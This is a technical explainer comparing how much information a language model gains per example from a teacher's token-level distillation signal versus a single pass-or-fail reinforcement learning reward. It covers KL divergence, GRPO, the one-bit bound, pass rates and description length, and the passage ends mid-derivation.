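# How much a language model learns per example from a teacher's tokens and from outcome rewards

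## Two training signals and the claim that compares them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters at each position to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This training, called next-token prediction, produces a model that writes fluently and has broad knowledge but often makes mistakes on problems that take many steps.

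The model can be trained further by distillation or by reinforcement learning. In distillation, the model in training (the student) learns to imitate a stronger model (the teacher), which provides a training signal at every token. In reinforcement learning, the student makes a complete attempt at a problem, called an episode or rollout, which can run to thousands of tokens. A program then checks the final answer and gives the attempt one outcome reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Many researchers have concluded that distillation must teach far more per example, because it gives thousands of signals where reinforcement learning gives one. This argument uses units from information theory, and its strength depends on exactly what those units measure.

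### Hard and soft labels

Suppose a student is partway through a word problem and the next token can only be "add", "subtract" or "multiply". The teacher assigns these tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the student assigns them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

With hard labels, the student trains on the one token the teacher sampled. If that token is "add", the loss is the student's surprisal at it, the negative logarithm of the probability the student had assigned, which is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The loss would be 10 bits for a token the student gave a probability of 1/1,024, and zero for one it was certain of. With soft labels, the student sees the teacher's whole distribution, and the loss is the student's surprisal averaged over that distribution, 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.75 bits. Hard labels also average 1.75 bits over many draws, so both kinds train the student toward the same distribution,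 but a single draw is noisy. One time in four, the teacher samples "multiply" and the update moves the student further from the teacher's distribution.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced knowledge distillation with soft labels in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, as a way to compress an ensemble into a single model that takes less compute to run. Nathan Lambert notes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that people now use "distillation" for any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, which usually means hard labels. Hard labels require only the teacher's text, whereas soft labels require the teacher's probabilities and a student that divides text into the same tokens. A less informative signal is the teacher's probability for only the token that the student wrote. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation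 for Large Language Models* that a low score on this signal suppresses the token without identifying a better one.

### One reward for a whole episode

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, a family of methods that share one formula. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

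Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the student's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the student's probability for token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$. The gradient of the log-probability, or score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The reward affects what the student learns only through the advantage $A_t$, a scalar that measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

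In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the student attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the three failures get −0.25 each. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43 here), which turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert writes that this division favours problems where nearly all attempts earn the same reward, but that dropping it gives less weight to the hard problems on which a rare success is most instructive. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem.

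GRPO also gives every token in an episode the same advantage. A failed solution may contain nine correct lines and one wrong one, and the tokens in all ten get −0.25. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a second network to estimate a separate value for each token, which requires holding another large model in memory.

Policy gradient methods train the student on episodes it has just produced. Text from the current student is on-policy, and text from any other source, including an earlier version of the same student, is off-policy. Song and Zheng treat this distinction as separate from "offline", which describes learning from a fixed collection, whoever wrote it. Whether text is on-policy or off-policy matters because the two kinds contain different prefixes. Suppose a student writes "7 × 8 = 54" in a fifth of its episodes and a teacher never does. A thousand student episodes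 would then include about 200 examples of continuing after that mistake, while a thousand teacher solutions would include none.

### Measuring guidance in bits

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source's outputs under its own distribution, $H(q) = -\sum_a q(a)\log_2 q(a)$. The teacher in the word problem has an entropy of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A perfect copy of the teacher would therefore still average 1.5 bits of surprisal at this position, so training can remove only 0.25 of the student's 1.75 bits. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

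KL divergence depends on which model's outputs it averages over. Forward KL, $\sum_a q(a)\log_2 \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$, averages the disagreement over what the teacher $q$ would write. Reverse KL, $\sum_a p(a)\log_2 \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, averages it over what the student $p$ would write. Suppose the teacher opens its solutions with "First" half the time and "Let" the other half, while the student opens with "First" 99% of the time and "Let" 1%. Forward KL is 2.33 bits, because half the time the teacher writes "Let", which the student almost never does. Reverse KL is 0.92 bits, because the student nearly always writes "First", which the teacher also writes half the time. If the two models were swapped, the two values would swap too. A student too small to copy its teacher exactly will thus tend to cover all the teacher's alternatives under forward KL and to settle on one of them under reverse KL.

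Lambert ties the direction of the KL loss to which model writes the training text, with forward KL for the teacher's text and reverse KL for the student's. This describes the common recipes well, but the two choices can be made independently, and Song and Zheng treat them separately. For example, a developer can let the student write the prefix and then apply forward KL to the teacher's full distribution at that point.

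Mutual information comes closest to measuring learning, although none of these quantities does so yet. It is defined as $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, the number of bits by which observing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. Suppose a question has four options that the student considers equally likely, so the student's uncertainty is 2 bits. A teacher who reveals the correct letter removes both bits. If the student instead guesses and receives an outcome reward, the guess is right a quarter of the time and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, three options remain, which leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the reward provides 0.81 bits of information.

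### The claim and its ancestry

John Schulman and colleagues made this comparison in *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They wrote that supervised learning arguably provides O(number of tokens) bits per episode, while policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method, provide only O(1). O(number of tokens) means that the amount of information grows at most in proportion to the episode's length, and O(1) means that it stays below a fixed limit however long the episode is. They estimated that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning when episodes are thousands of tokens long.

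A month later, Kevin Lu and colleagues applied the argument to distillation in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*. They wrote that reinforcement learning teaches O(1) bits per episode and distillation teaches O(N), where N is the number of tokens. Schulman and colleagues had written "provides" rather than "teaches", and had called their figure an upper bound on what training absorbs. They had added that a student that never earns a reward learns nothing.

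Lu and colleagues sorted training methods by who writes the text and how often a signal arrives:

| | One signal per episode (sparse) | A signal at every token (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own text (on-policy) | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
| Text from another source (off-policy) | (no entry) | Supervised fine-tuning, including distillation on teacher text |

They compared the three occupied cells to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning resembles playing games without a coach, where the player learns who won but not which moves decided it. Off-policy distillation resembles watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each token of the student's own text, resembles having each of your own moves graded from "blunder" to "brilliant". The empty cell would hold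 methods that learn from somebody else's graded episodes. Older game-playing agents that trained on stored games come close to this.

Researchers were already ranking kinds of learning by how many bits they provide almost nine years before these posts. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave a plenary lecture on "Predictive Learning" at the NIPS machine-learning conference in Barcelona in December 2016 (Hendrich, 2017, *NIPS 2016 Highlights*). He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry, as quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*. His slides from the following month, *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), gave figures of "a few bits for some samples" for reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample for supervised learning, and millions for unsupervised learning.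 The same slides quote Geoffrey Hinton's reasoning that a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses and a life of 10⁹ seconds needs some 10⁵ constraints per second, which only perception can supply. LeCun labeled the millions "unreliable bits", but later versions of the argument often omit this qualification.

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". Karpathy gave the example of a model that attempts a maths problem a hundred times and gets the right answer in three. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. His complaint is partly about how little information the reward provides and partly about how credit and blame are assigned to tokens. A larger reward signal at the end would not fix the second problem. Karpathy also said that the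 imitation used before reinforcement learning was much worse.

### Three questions in one

"Bits per episode" can mean how many bits a signal can carry, how many of those bits concern the task, or how much they improve performance. The O(1) and O(N) figures describe only the first.

A teacher's tokens can carry far more information per token than an outcome reward. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, though the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the figure at about 3 bits once a model predicts text well. A pass-or-fail reward after 10,000 tokens carries at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. These are upper limits, and the essay warns that a higher limit does not guarantee more learning. The low limit also does not apply to all reinforcement learning. Schulman and colleagues proved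 their bound for policy gradients, and they note that an algorithm that also learns to predict its environment could extract more from each episode.

Relevant bits are harder to count. If the teacher writes a 300-token explanation before giving the letter in the four-option question, the explanation carries about 300 bits, assuming roughly 1 bit of surprisal per token, which Thinking Machines gives as typical for language-model datasets. The student's uncertainty about the letter was 2 bits, so at most 2 of the 300 can be about the letter. Some of the others may demonstrate a method that also works on the next problem, while others reflect only the teacher's style, such as a habit of beginning with "Let". Repetition also inflates the count, because two different prefixes can produce nearly the same parameter update, according to *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

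The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) answers its title question by appealing only to relevance. It argues that next-token prediction supplies many bits about the wrong objective, while each reward bit is about success itself. As evidence, it observes that next-token training on a student's own successful episodes works less well than policy gradients, even though the loss covers every token. The essay calls its argument speculative and reports no experiment. Much of the puzzle also disappears if we count only information that is new to the student. The student wrote those tokens, so they contain nothing new to it except the fact that a checker accepted them. This is the same information as the outcome reward, at most 1 bit per attempt, however many tokens the loss covers.

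Writers often infer better performance from a denser signal without noticing that this is a further step. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a self-distillation method for long reasoning problems, counts O(1) bits per episode for sparse rewards and O(T) for distillation over T tokens. It concludes that the T-fold rise in density "translates directly to improved sample efficiency". But it reports 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps, whereas a direct translation would mean 5,000 times fewer for an episode of 5,000 tokens.

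How much a bit improves a student also depends on what the student can already do. A student that already solves a problem by a good method one time in three may need only a few bits to use that method every time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges that reinforcement learning still provides few bits and could not teach a model language from scratch. Sources also define "efficiency" differently. Lu and colleagues count bits per episode, the Oxford essay counts them per token of computation, and *SRPO* counts gradient steps, so a method can be far ahead on one measure and barely ahead on another.

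## How much information one outcome reward can carry

Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines proved, with a short argument from information theory, that a model trained with policy gradients learns at most one bit on average from a pass-or-fail reward. The argument's assumptions hold for a typical maths problem but fail for some other kinds of training.

### Deriving the one-bit bound

For each problem, a checker accepts some answers and rejects others by a rule the student does not know in advance. This rule is the reward function, $R$. If a problem has a single numerical answer, learning $R$ means learning that number.

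The student writes an episode $\tau$, the checker scores it, and the training algorithm computes the update

$$G = S \cdot A, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $S$ is the score function summed over the episode's tokens, and $A$ is the advantage. We want an upper bound on $I(G;R)$, the information the update $G$ provides about the reward function $R$. We condition every term below on the student's current parameters and training history.

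The derivation begins with the data processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation can add information about the source of its input. A pupil's average mark, for example, cannot reveal more about the pupil than the individual marks do. Since the algorithm calculates $G$ from $S$ and $A$,

$$I(G;R) \le I(S,A;R) = I(S;R) + I(A;R \mid S)$$

The right-hand side splits the information into what the episode provides and what the advantage adds. The episode provides nothing. The student wrote it from its current parameters without consulting the checker, so the text contains no evidence about $R$ that the history lacked. Only the advantage remains, and it cannot provide more information than there was uncertainty about its value:

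$$I(G;R) \le I(A;R \mid S) \le H(A)$$

If the algorithm compares each reward with a fixed baseline, the advantage has two possible values, one for a pass and one for a failure, so $H(A)$ is at most 1 bit. If the advantage had $B$ possible values, the limit would be $\log_2 B$ bits. The limit does not depend on the length of the episode or the size of the model.

*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, works through the same proof and checks it by simulation. The student guesses one symbol from a vocabulary in which every symbol is equally likely to be correct, and learns only whether the guess was right. The measured information closely followed the entropy of the reward and never exceeded 1 bit.

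Setting $I(S;R)$ to zero is the step most likely to fail in practice. A coding agent may run a test halfway through an episode and see that its function returned 15 instead of 12. The episode then contains evidence about what the checker will accept, so the update as a whole can carry more than one bit.

The bound also limits how much an update can reveal about $R$, but not how much it can change the student. Suppose a student solves a problem on its first pass through the training set and solves it again on the second. The history already contains the answer, so the second reward provides zero bits about $R$, but the update still makes the correct answer more likely.

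Thinking Machines notes that its analysis mirrors earlier work on optimization, in which an algorithm looks for the minimum of an unknown function by querying an oracle. Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, showed that the algorithm must gather enough information about the function to minimize it, which sets a lower limit on the number of queries. In one of their examples, the function is a parabola with its lowest point between 0 and 1, and the oracle returns the height and slope at any point the algorithm chooses. If these values are exact, one query is enough. If they contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum value takes a number of queries proportional to $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. An outcome reward resembles an oracle that returns only "too high" or "too low". Such an oracle would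 provide at most one bit per query, and locating the lowest point to within a thousandth of the range would take ten queries.

### Why a gradient with billions of entries adds nothing

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, even though the update to a large model is a list of billions of numbers. *sft v rl* records that researchers raised the size of the update as an objection online soon after Schulman's post appeared. With a fixed baseline of 0.25, a pass produces the update $+0.75\,S$ and a failure produces $-0.25\,S$. Anyone with the student's parameters and the text of the episode could calculate both updates exactly before the checker ran, so the reward only selects one of two known options.

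The update also contains a great deal of information about which tokens the student happened to sample. An episode of 5,000 tokens, at half a bit of surprisal each, contains 2,500 bits of random choices. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) treat these choices as noise because the text without its reward contains no useful signal for improving at the task. They calculate the relevant information as the entropy of the reward times the number of attempts.

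The sampled text is more than noise, because it determines which behaviour the reward strengthens or weakens. When an episode succeeds through a general method, one bit of reward can make that method more likely on many other problems, but the same bit strengthens a bad habit if the episode reached the right number by luck.

### How the information depends on the pass rate

One bit is the maximum, and most rewards provide less. For a student with pass rate $p$, the entropy of a pass-or-fail reward is

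$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This function peaks at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends, where the outcome is a foregone conclusion.

| Pass rate | Surprisal of a success (bits) | Average information per attempt (bits) | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 88 |
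| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 5,500 |

A single reward can carry much more than one bit, because the one-bit limit applies to the average over all rewards. *sft v rl* records an argument by the researcher Rishabh Agarwal that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The rarer success does have a higher surprisal, about 20 bits compared with 3.3. But the student needs a million attempts, on average, to obtain it, and the other 999,999 rewards provide almost no information.

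The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this curve to argue that reinforcement learning is even less efficient than its long episodes suggest. He considered one-token answers. A student that assigns the correct token probability $p$ gains $-\log_2 p$ bits from seeing that token as a label, and at most $H(p)$ bits from guessing and receiving a reward. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 has a pass rate $p$ of about 0.00001. The label then provides 16.6 bits and the reward at most 0.00018, a ratio of about 92,000.

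Patel considers it misleading to plot the reward curve with pass rates spaced evenly from 0 to 1, which makes rewards look reasonably informative. On his reading of scaling laws, raising a pass rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 takes about as much compute as raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001. He therefore redrew the curve with a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold improvement the same width. Pass rates above 0.5 then occupy only 6% of the range from 0.00001 to 1. On this account, rewards become informative only once the model is already good.

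This argument depends heavily on the choice of axis in Patel's plot, and scaling laws do not clearly support that choice. They describe how a model's loss falls with compute, usually as a power law, in which cutting the loss by a given percentage always requires multiplying compute by the same factor. For a one-token answer, raising the pass rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 cuts the loss from 16.6 to 13.3 bits, or by a fifth. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the loss from 6.6 to 3.3 bits, or by half. Under a simple power law, the second improvement would take much more compute, so a model would spend more of its training at pass rates where rewards are informative than the plot implies.

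His practical conclusion does not depend on the axis. A low pass rate provides little information and makes training erratic. At a pass rate of 1%, 37% of batches of 100 attempts contain no success, and a few successes dominate the update in the rest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* disputes the pessimistic reading of the bit count but agrees that a model needs a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning begins. It describes reaching that rate as one purpose of "mid-training", in which developers continue next-token prediction on text that resembles the target task.

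### Rewards and labels above a 50% pass rate

Patel's two curves cross at a pass rate of 0.5, so he states that a reward is more informative than a label above that rate. At a pass rate of 0.8, his formulas give 0.32 bits for the label and 0.72 bits for the reward.

The 0.32 bits are the surprisal of the label if it turns out to be the answer the student considered 80% likely, whereas the 0.72 bits are an average over passing and failing. A fair comparison averages both. If the student assigns accurate probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to three possible answers, seeing the label provides 0.92 bits on average. Guessing the most likely answer and seeing the reward provides 0.72 bits on average. The reward provides 0.2 bits less because the guess fails a fifth of the time, and each failure leaves two equally likely answers, or one bit of uncertainty. With only two possible answers, the label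 and the reward would be equally informative, since ruling out one answer establishes the other.

When a problem has a single correct answer, the reward provides no more information about that answer than the label does. This follows from the data processing inequality, because a student that has the correct answer can work out whether any guess would have passed. The argument does not extend to tasks with many correct answers, such as writing a program. A teacher's working program does not show whether a student's differently written program also works, so a reward for the student's own attempt can provide information that the teacher's example does not.

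### Groups of attempts

GRPO samples several attempts at each problem, but the information from their rewards does not always grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Suppose a student answers "7 × 8" eight times, four times with 54 and four times with 56, and that before any rewards arrive the two answers seem equally likely to be correct. Each reward on its own provides 1 bit, but all eight together also provide only 1 bit, because any one of them shows which answer is correct and so determines the other seven.

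*sft v rl* proves a general limit for problems where the reward depends only on the final answer. If $K$ attempts contain $M$ distinct final answers, at most one of those answers is correct. This allows only $M+1$ patterns of rewards, so the rewards provide at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. For eight attempts with eight different answers, the limit is 3.17 bits, but the actual figure is often far lower. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of 1,000 numbers and the student tries eight of them, the rewards provide 0.09 bits, because all eight are probably wrong.

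For programs and proofs, the checker judges each attempt on its own merits, so learning that one works may reveal little about another. If the verdicts are independent, their entropies add up to $K \cdot H(p)$, which can reach $K$ bits. Morris and colleagues use this count, as do Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. For maths problems with a single final answer, it is only an upper limit, because it includes uncertainty about which answer the student will write, and the text of the attempts settles that before the rewards arrive.

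Subtracting the group's average reward makes the updates less noisy but does not raise either limit, because the algorithm calculates the average from the same rewards. GRPO also discards some information. If all eight answers in a group fail, the rewards show that those answers are wrong, but every advantage is zero, so the student learns nothing from those rewards. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, a group of eight has a 99% chance of containing both a success and a failure at a pass rate of 0.5, a 66% chance at 0.125 and an 8% chance at 0.01.

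Zhu and colleagues tested whether moving problems toward a 50% pass rate speeds up training. When only one or two of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, their method restarted the student model partway through a successful attempt. When six or seven succeeded, it restarted the model partway through a failed one. In one problem, the model had to work out how many of 50 students can score above the class average. Seven of eight attempts gave the correct answer, 49, and the eighth claimed that at most half the class could be above average. When the model had to continue from that mistaken opening, four of eight attempts reached 49. The algorithm rewarded or penalized only the new text, not the replayed opening.

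On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with better-balanced rewards reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. A 32-billion-parameter model did so 1.55 times as fast as with the ordinary method. The best score rose only for the 14-billion model, from 27.4% to 29.5%, and stayed about the same for the 32-billion model and two smaller models trained on maths. In these runs, better-balanced rewards therefore mostly made learning faster, but Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

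The experiment supports the pass-rate curve but doesn't separate the effect of pass rate from other effects. Part of the time saved on software tasks came from replaying old text instead of generating new text, and the replayed openings also changed which prefixes the student practised on. A comparison on the smallest model is better evidence. Helping the student only on hard problems made training 1.13 times as fast, and also making easy problems harder raised this to 1.92 times. The curve predicts that both changes help, because the reward carries as little information when the student nearly always succeeds as when it nearly always fails.

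The method also balanced successes and failures better on average than on individual problems. After one success in eight attempts, restarted groups averaged 3.87 successes, but only 28% had between three and five. If every attempt had passed with probability 0.5, 71% of groups would have fallen in that range. Many problems had evidently moved from one extreme to the other, so finer control may bring further gains.

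### Bits per generated token

Toby Ord's estimate of 0.0001 bits per token, from his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, depends on how long episodes are. Leading companies rarely publish episode lengths, so Ord estimated them from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American maths competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000, so Ord's figure of 10,000 tokens per bit is conservative.

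For long agent tasks, Ord estimates less than 1 bit per million tokens. He began with tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including text the model read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that the model would write about 1 million of those tokens. His guess is much less certain than the DeepSeek figures, but even if it were off by a factor of several, that would not close a gap this large.

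Both estimates use the best case, a pass rate of 50%. At 1%, a 10,000-token episode provides about 0.08 bits, so each bit takes about 124,000 tokens. Ord points out that outcome rewards also provide little information in the last stage of training, when developers want to raise a model's reliability above 99% on tasks it can already do.

Ord warns that these figures are only upper limits. He also notes that some bits are more valuable than others, since whether a model succeeds at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth little. He therefore accepts that the calculation may matter much less than it first seems to. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can still produce great depth in the skills it targets, and that the shortage of information will show up as a lack of breadth.

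The one-bit bound assumes independence, and agents' episodes are the most likely to break that assumption because agents read test results, web pages and error messages as they work. It is unclear how much information a policy gradient extracts from this material, because policy gradients do not train the student to predict the text it reads.

### Raising the limit

The limit depends on the feedback developers choose to give, and the simplest way to raise it is to give partial credit. Scoring a program by how many of ten tests it passes allows 11 possible rewards, which raises the limit to 3.46 bits. Ord notes that a reward given as a 32-bit number would raise the theoretical limit to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. A graded reward reaches its limit only if every score is equally likely. If a model's programs nearly always pass either all ten tests or none,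 the reward still provides about one bit at most.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewarding programs for the fraction of tests they pass with rewarding them only if they pass every test. Partial credit produced faster progress early in training. By the end, it slightly improved the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered the chance of solving it in many. In the main experiment, models trained with the two rewards learned to solve nearly the same training problems, with only 97 solved under one reward but not the other. The additional bits in partial credit described how close a failed program came to passing, which seems to have helped the student improve sooner but not solve new problems.

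Checks during the episode can raise the limit much further. *sft v rl* shows that an episode can provide up to $T$ bits if a checker gives a pass-or-fail verdict at each of $T$ steps. For example, if a student must guess a string of ten binary digits, a verdict on each digit reveals the whole string, which is 10 bits. A single verdict on the whole string has a 1-in-1,024 chance of being a pass and provides 0.011 bits on average, about 900 times less.

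Verdicts on ten reasoning steps rarely provide ten bits, however, because the steps depend on one another. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the verdicts show only where that mistake occurred. There are 11 possibilities, including no mistake, so the verdicts carry at most 3.46 bits, the same limit as for ten tests scored together.

An algorithm can also give each token its own advantage without any additional feedback. Proximal Policy Optimization does this with a second network, but that network learned from earlier outcome rewards, so its estimates contain no new information about the task. They can still make training more efficient by assigning credit and blame to tokens more accurately.

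Thinking Machines' bound does not apply to model-based reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm also learns to predict its environment. Suppose a coding agent's program crashes. With a policy gradient, the agent learns only that it failed. A model-based method would also train the agent to predict the error message, which may identify the faulty line and the value that caused the crash. The episode could then provide many bits even if the final reward was entirely predictable.

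## How much information a teacher's tokens can carry

A 1,000-token solution from a teacher carries about 16,600 bits if we count by the size of the vocabulary, and about 1,000 bits if we count by how improbable the text is under the student model. If the student would have solved the problem once in 1,024 attempts, the solution carries only 10 bits about which answers are right. A longer solution automatically increases the first two counts, but not the third.

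### Vocabulary size and surprisal

Picking one token out of $V$ equally likely tokens takes $\log_2 V$ bits, which is 15.6 for GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 and 16.6 for GPT-4's of about 100,000. Real text carries less information per token because some tokens are far more common than others. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a figure of about 11 bits per token for a model that uses only token frequencies, and about 3 for a trained model that also uses the preceding tokens.

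Ord checked the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. He assumed about 10¹² parameters, which take up 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and about 10¹³ training tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match is probably a coincidence. Ord counted every bit used to store a parameter, but experiments that Thinking Machines cites found that networks can hold only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could retain about 0.2 bits per token, so most of the information in its training text was not stored in its parameters.

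The surprisal of a text also depends on the model predicting it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the average surprisal of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the test text as a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company held out of training. The averages are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These figures use natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, so dividing by 0.693 converts them to 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. The recent model's average surprisal on the same code is therefore about a quarter lower than GPT-3.5's. Code is more repetitive than most prose, which may explain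 part of the gap between these figures and Ord's 3 bits.

### The description length of a training set

Thinking Machines extends the surprisal count to a whole dataset by adding up a student's losses on every token during its first pass through the data. The total is a description length, an upper bound on the number of bits needed to memorize the dataset.

To see why, suppose you send the dataset to someone who has an identical copy of the student and the same training algorithm. A standard code can encode a token to which the student assigns probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. After the receiver decodes each token, both copies train on it before the next one is sent. At the end the receiver has the entire dataset, and the length of the message is the sum of the student's losses. This sum includes only the first pass through the data, because on later passes the student partly remembers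 the text. For 10,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens each, with an average loss of 1 bit per token, the message is 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Thinking Machines notes that this total overestimates what a student must absorb to predict new text. A dataset contains patterns that recur elsewhere and accidents that do not, and memorizing it requires both. The minimum description length principle separates them. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives a version for learners with limited computing time:

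$$\mathrm{MDL}_T(D) = \min_{P}\left\{\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_P(D)\right]\right\}$$

Here $P$ is a program that predicts the data $D$ within the time limit $T$, and $\ell(P)$ is its length in bits. The other term is the number of bits needed to specify the data once the receiver has the program. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it measures how much structure a learner with the same time limit could find in the data.

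*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the losses during training to estimate how much a model has learned. Suppose a student's loss averages 1.1 bits per token over 10 million tokens and ends at 1 bit. Encoding the text with the student as it trains takes 11 million bits, but the finished model could encode the same text in about 10 million. The difference of 1 million bits is an estimate of how much the model learned, and the other 10 million bits encode details it still cannot predict.

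The paper also uses a code designed for distillation, whose length at each step is the KL divergence between teacher and student. This can be far shorter than the surprisal, because the sender and receiver can share a list of random numbers in advance and use it to reproduce the teacher's random choices. They then need bits mainly for the disagreement between the two models. In the word problem with "add", "subtract" and "multiply", the code length falls from 1.75 bits per token to about 0.25 over a long text, apart from a small overhead. The teacher in the paper's experiments was still training, and distilling from an average of its recent versions shortened the code by reducing noise.

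### What the full distribution adds

A soft label contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At 16 bits per probability, a vocabulary of 100,000 makes 1.6 million bits for a single position, yet a hard label trains the student toward the same target. For a prefix $s$ that the teacher wrote, the average hard-label gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[-\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid s)\right] = -\sum_a q(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

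The middle expression is the soft-label gradient, which equals the gradient of forward KL because the teacher's entropy does not depend on the student's parameters $\theta$. A sampled token therefore gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient, meaning its errors average to zero over many draws.

The word problem shows how large those errors are. A language model calculates a score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own:

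| Label | "add" | "subtract" | "multiply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "add" (sampled half the time) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| "subtract" (a quarter) | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.50 |
| "multiply" (a quarter) | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.50 |

The hard-label rows, weighted by how often the teacher samples each token, average exactly to the soft-label row, although none of them resembles it closely. The full distribution adds precision. A student that sees only sampled tokens would need 100 samples from the same prefix to estimate a probability of one half with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Teachers almost never write the same long prefix 100 times, so the student has to average over similar prefixes instead.

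Sampling noise also persists after the student has matched the teacher. Soft labels then produce no update, but each hard label still pushes the student away from the correct probabilities. Developers can reduce this effect with larger batches or smaller steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes a sudden drop in loss when developers lower the step size late in pretraining, and attributes it to a better signal-to-noise ratio.

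The estimate is unbiased only if the developer samples from the teacher's actual distribution. If the developer always takes the teacher's most likely token, every example contains "add", and the student learns to give it a probability of 100% instead of the teacher's 50%.

### The limit on feedback at every token

The derivation of the one-bit bound extends to feedback at every token. Let $Z$ be whatever the student is trying to find out, such as the correct solution or the teacher's habits. The student writes an episode $\tau$ of $T$ tokens and receives feedback $F_t$ on each one, where $F_t$ has $k_t$ possible values. If $G$ is the resulting update, then

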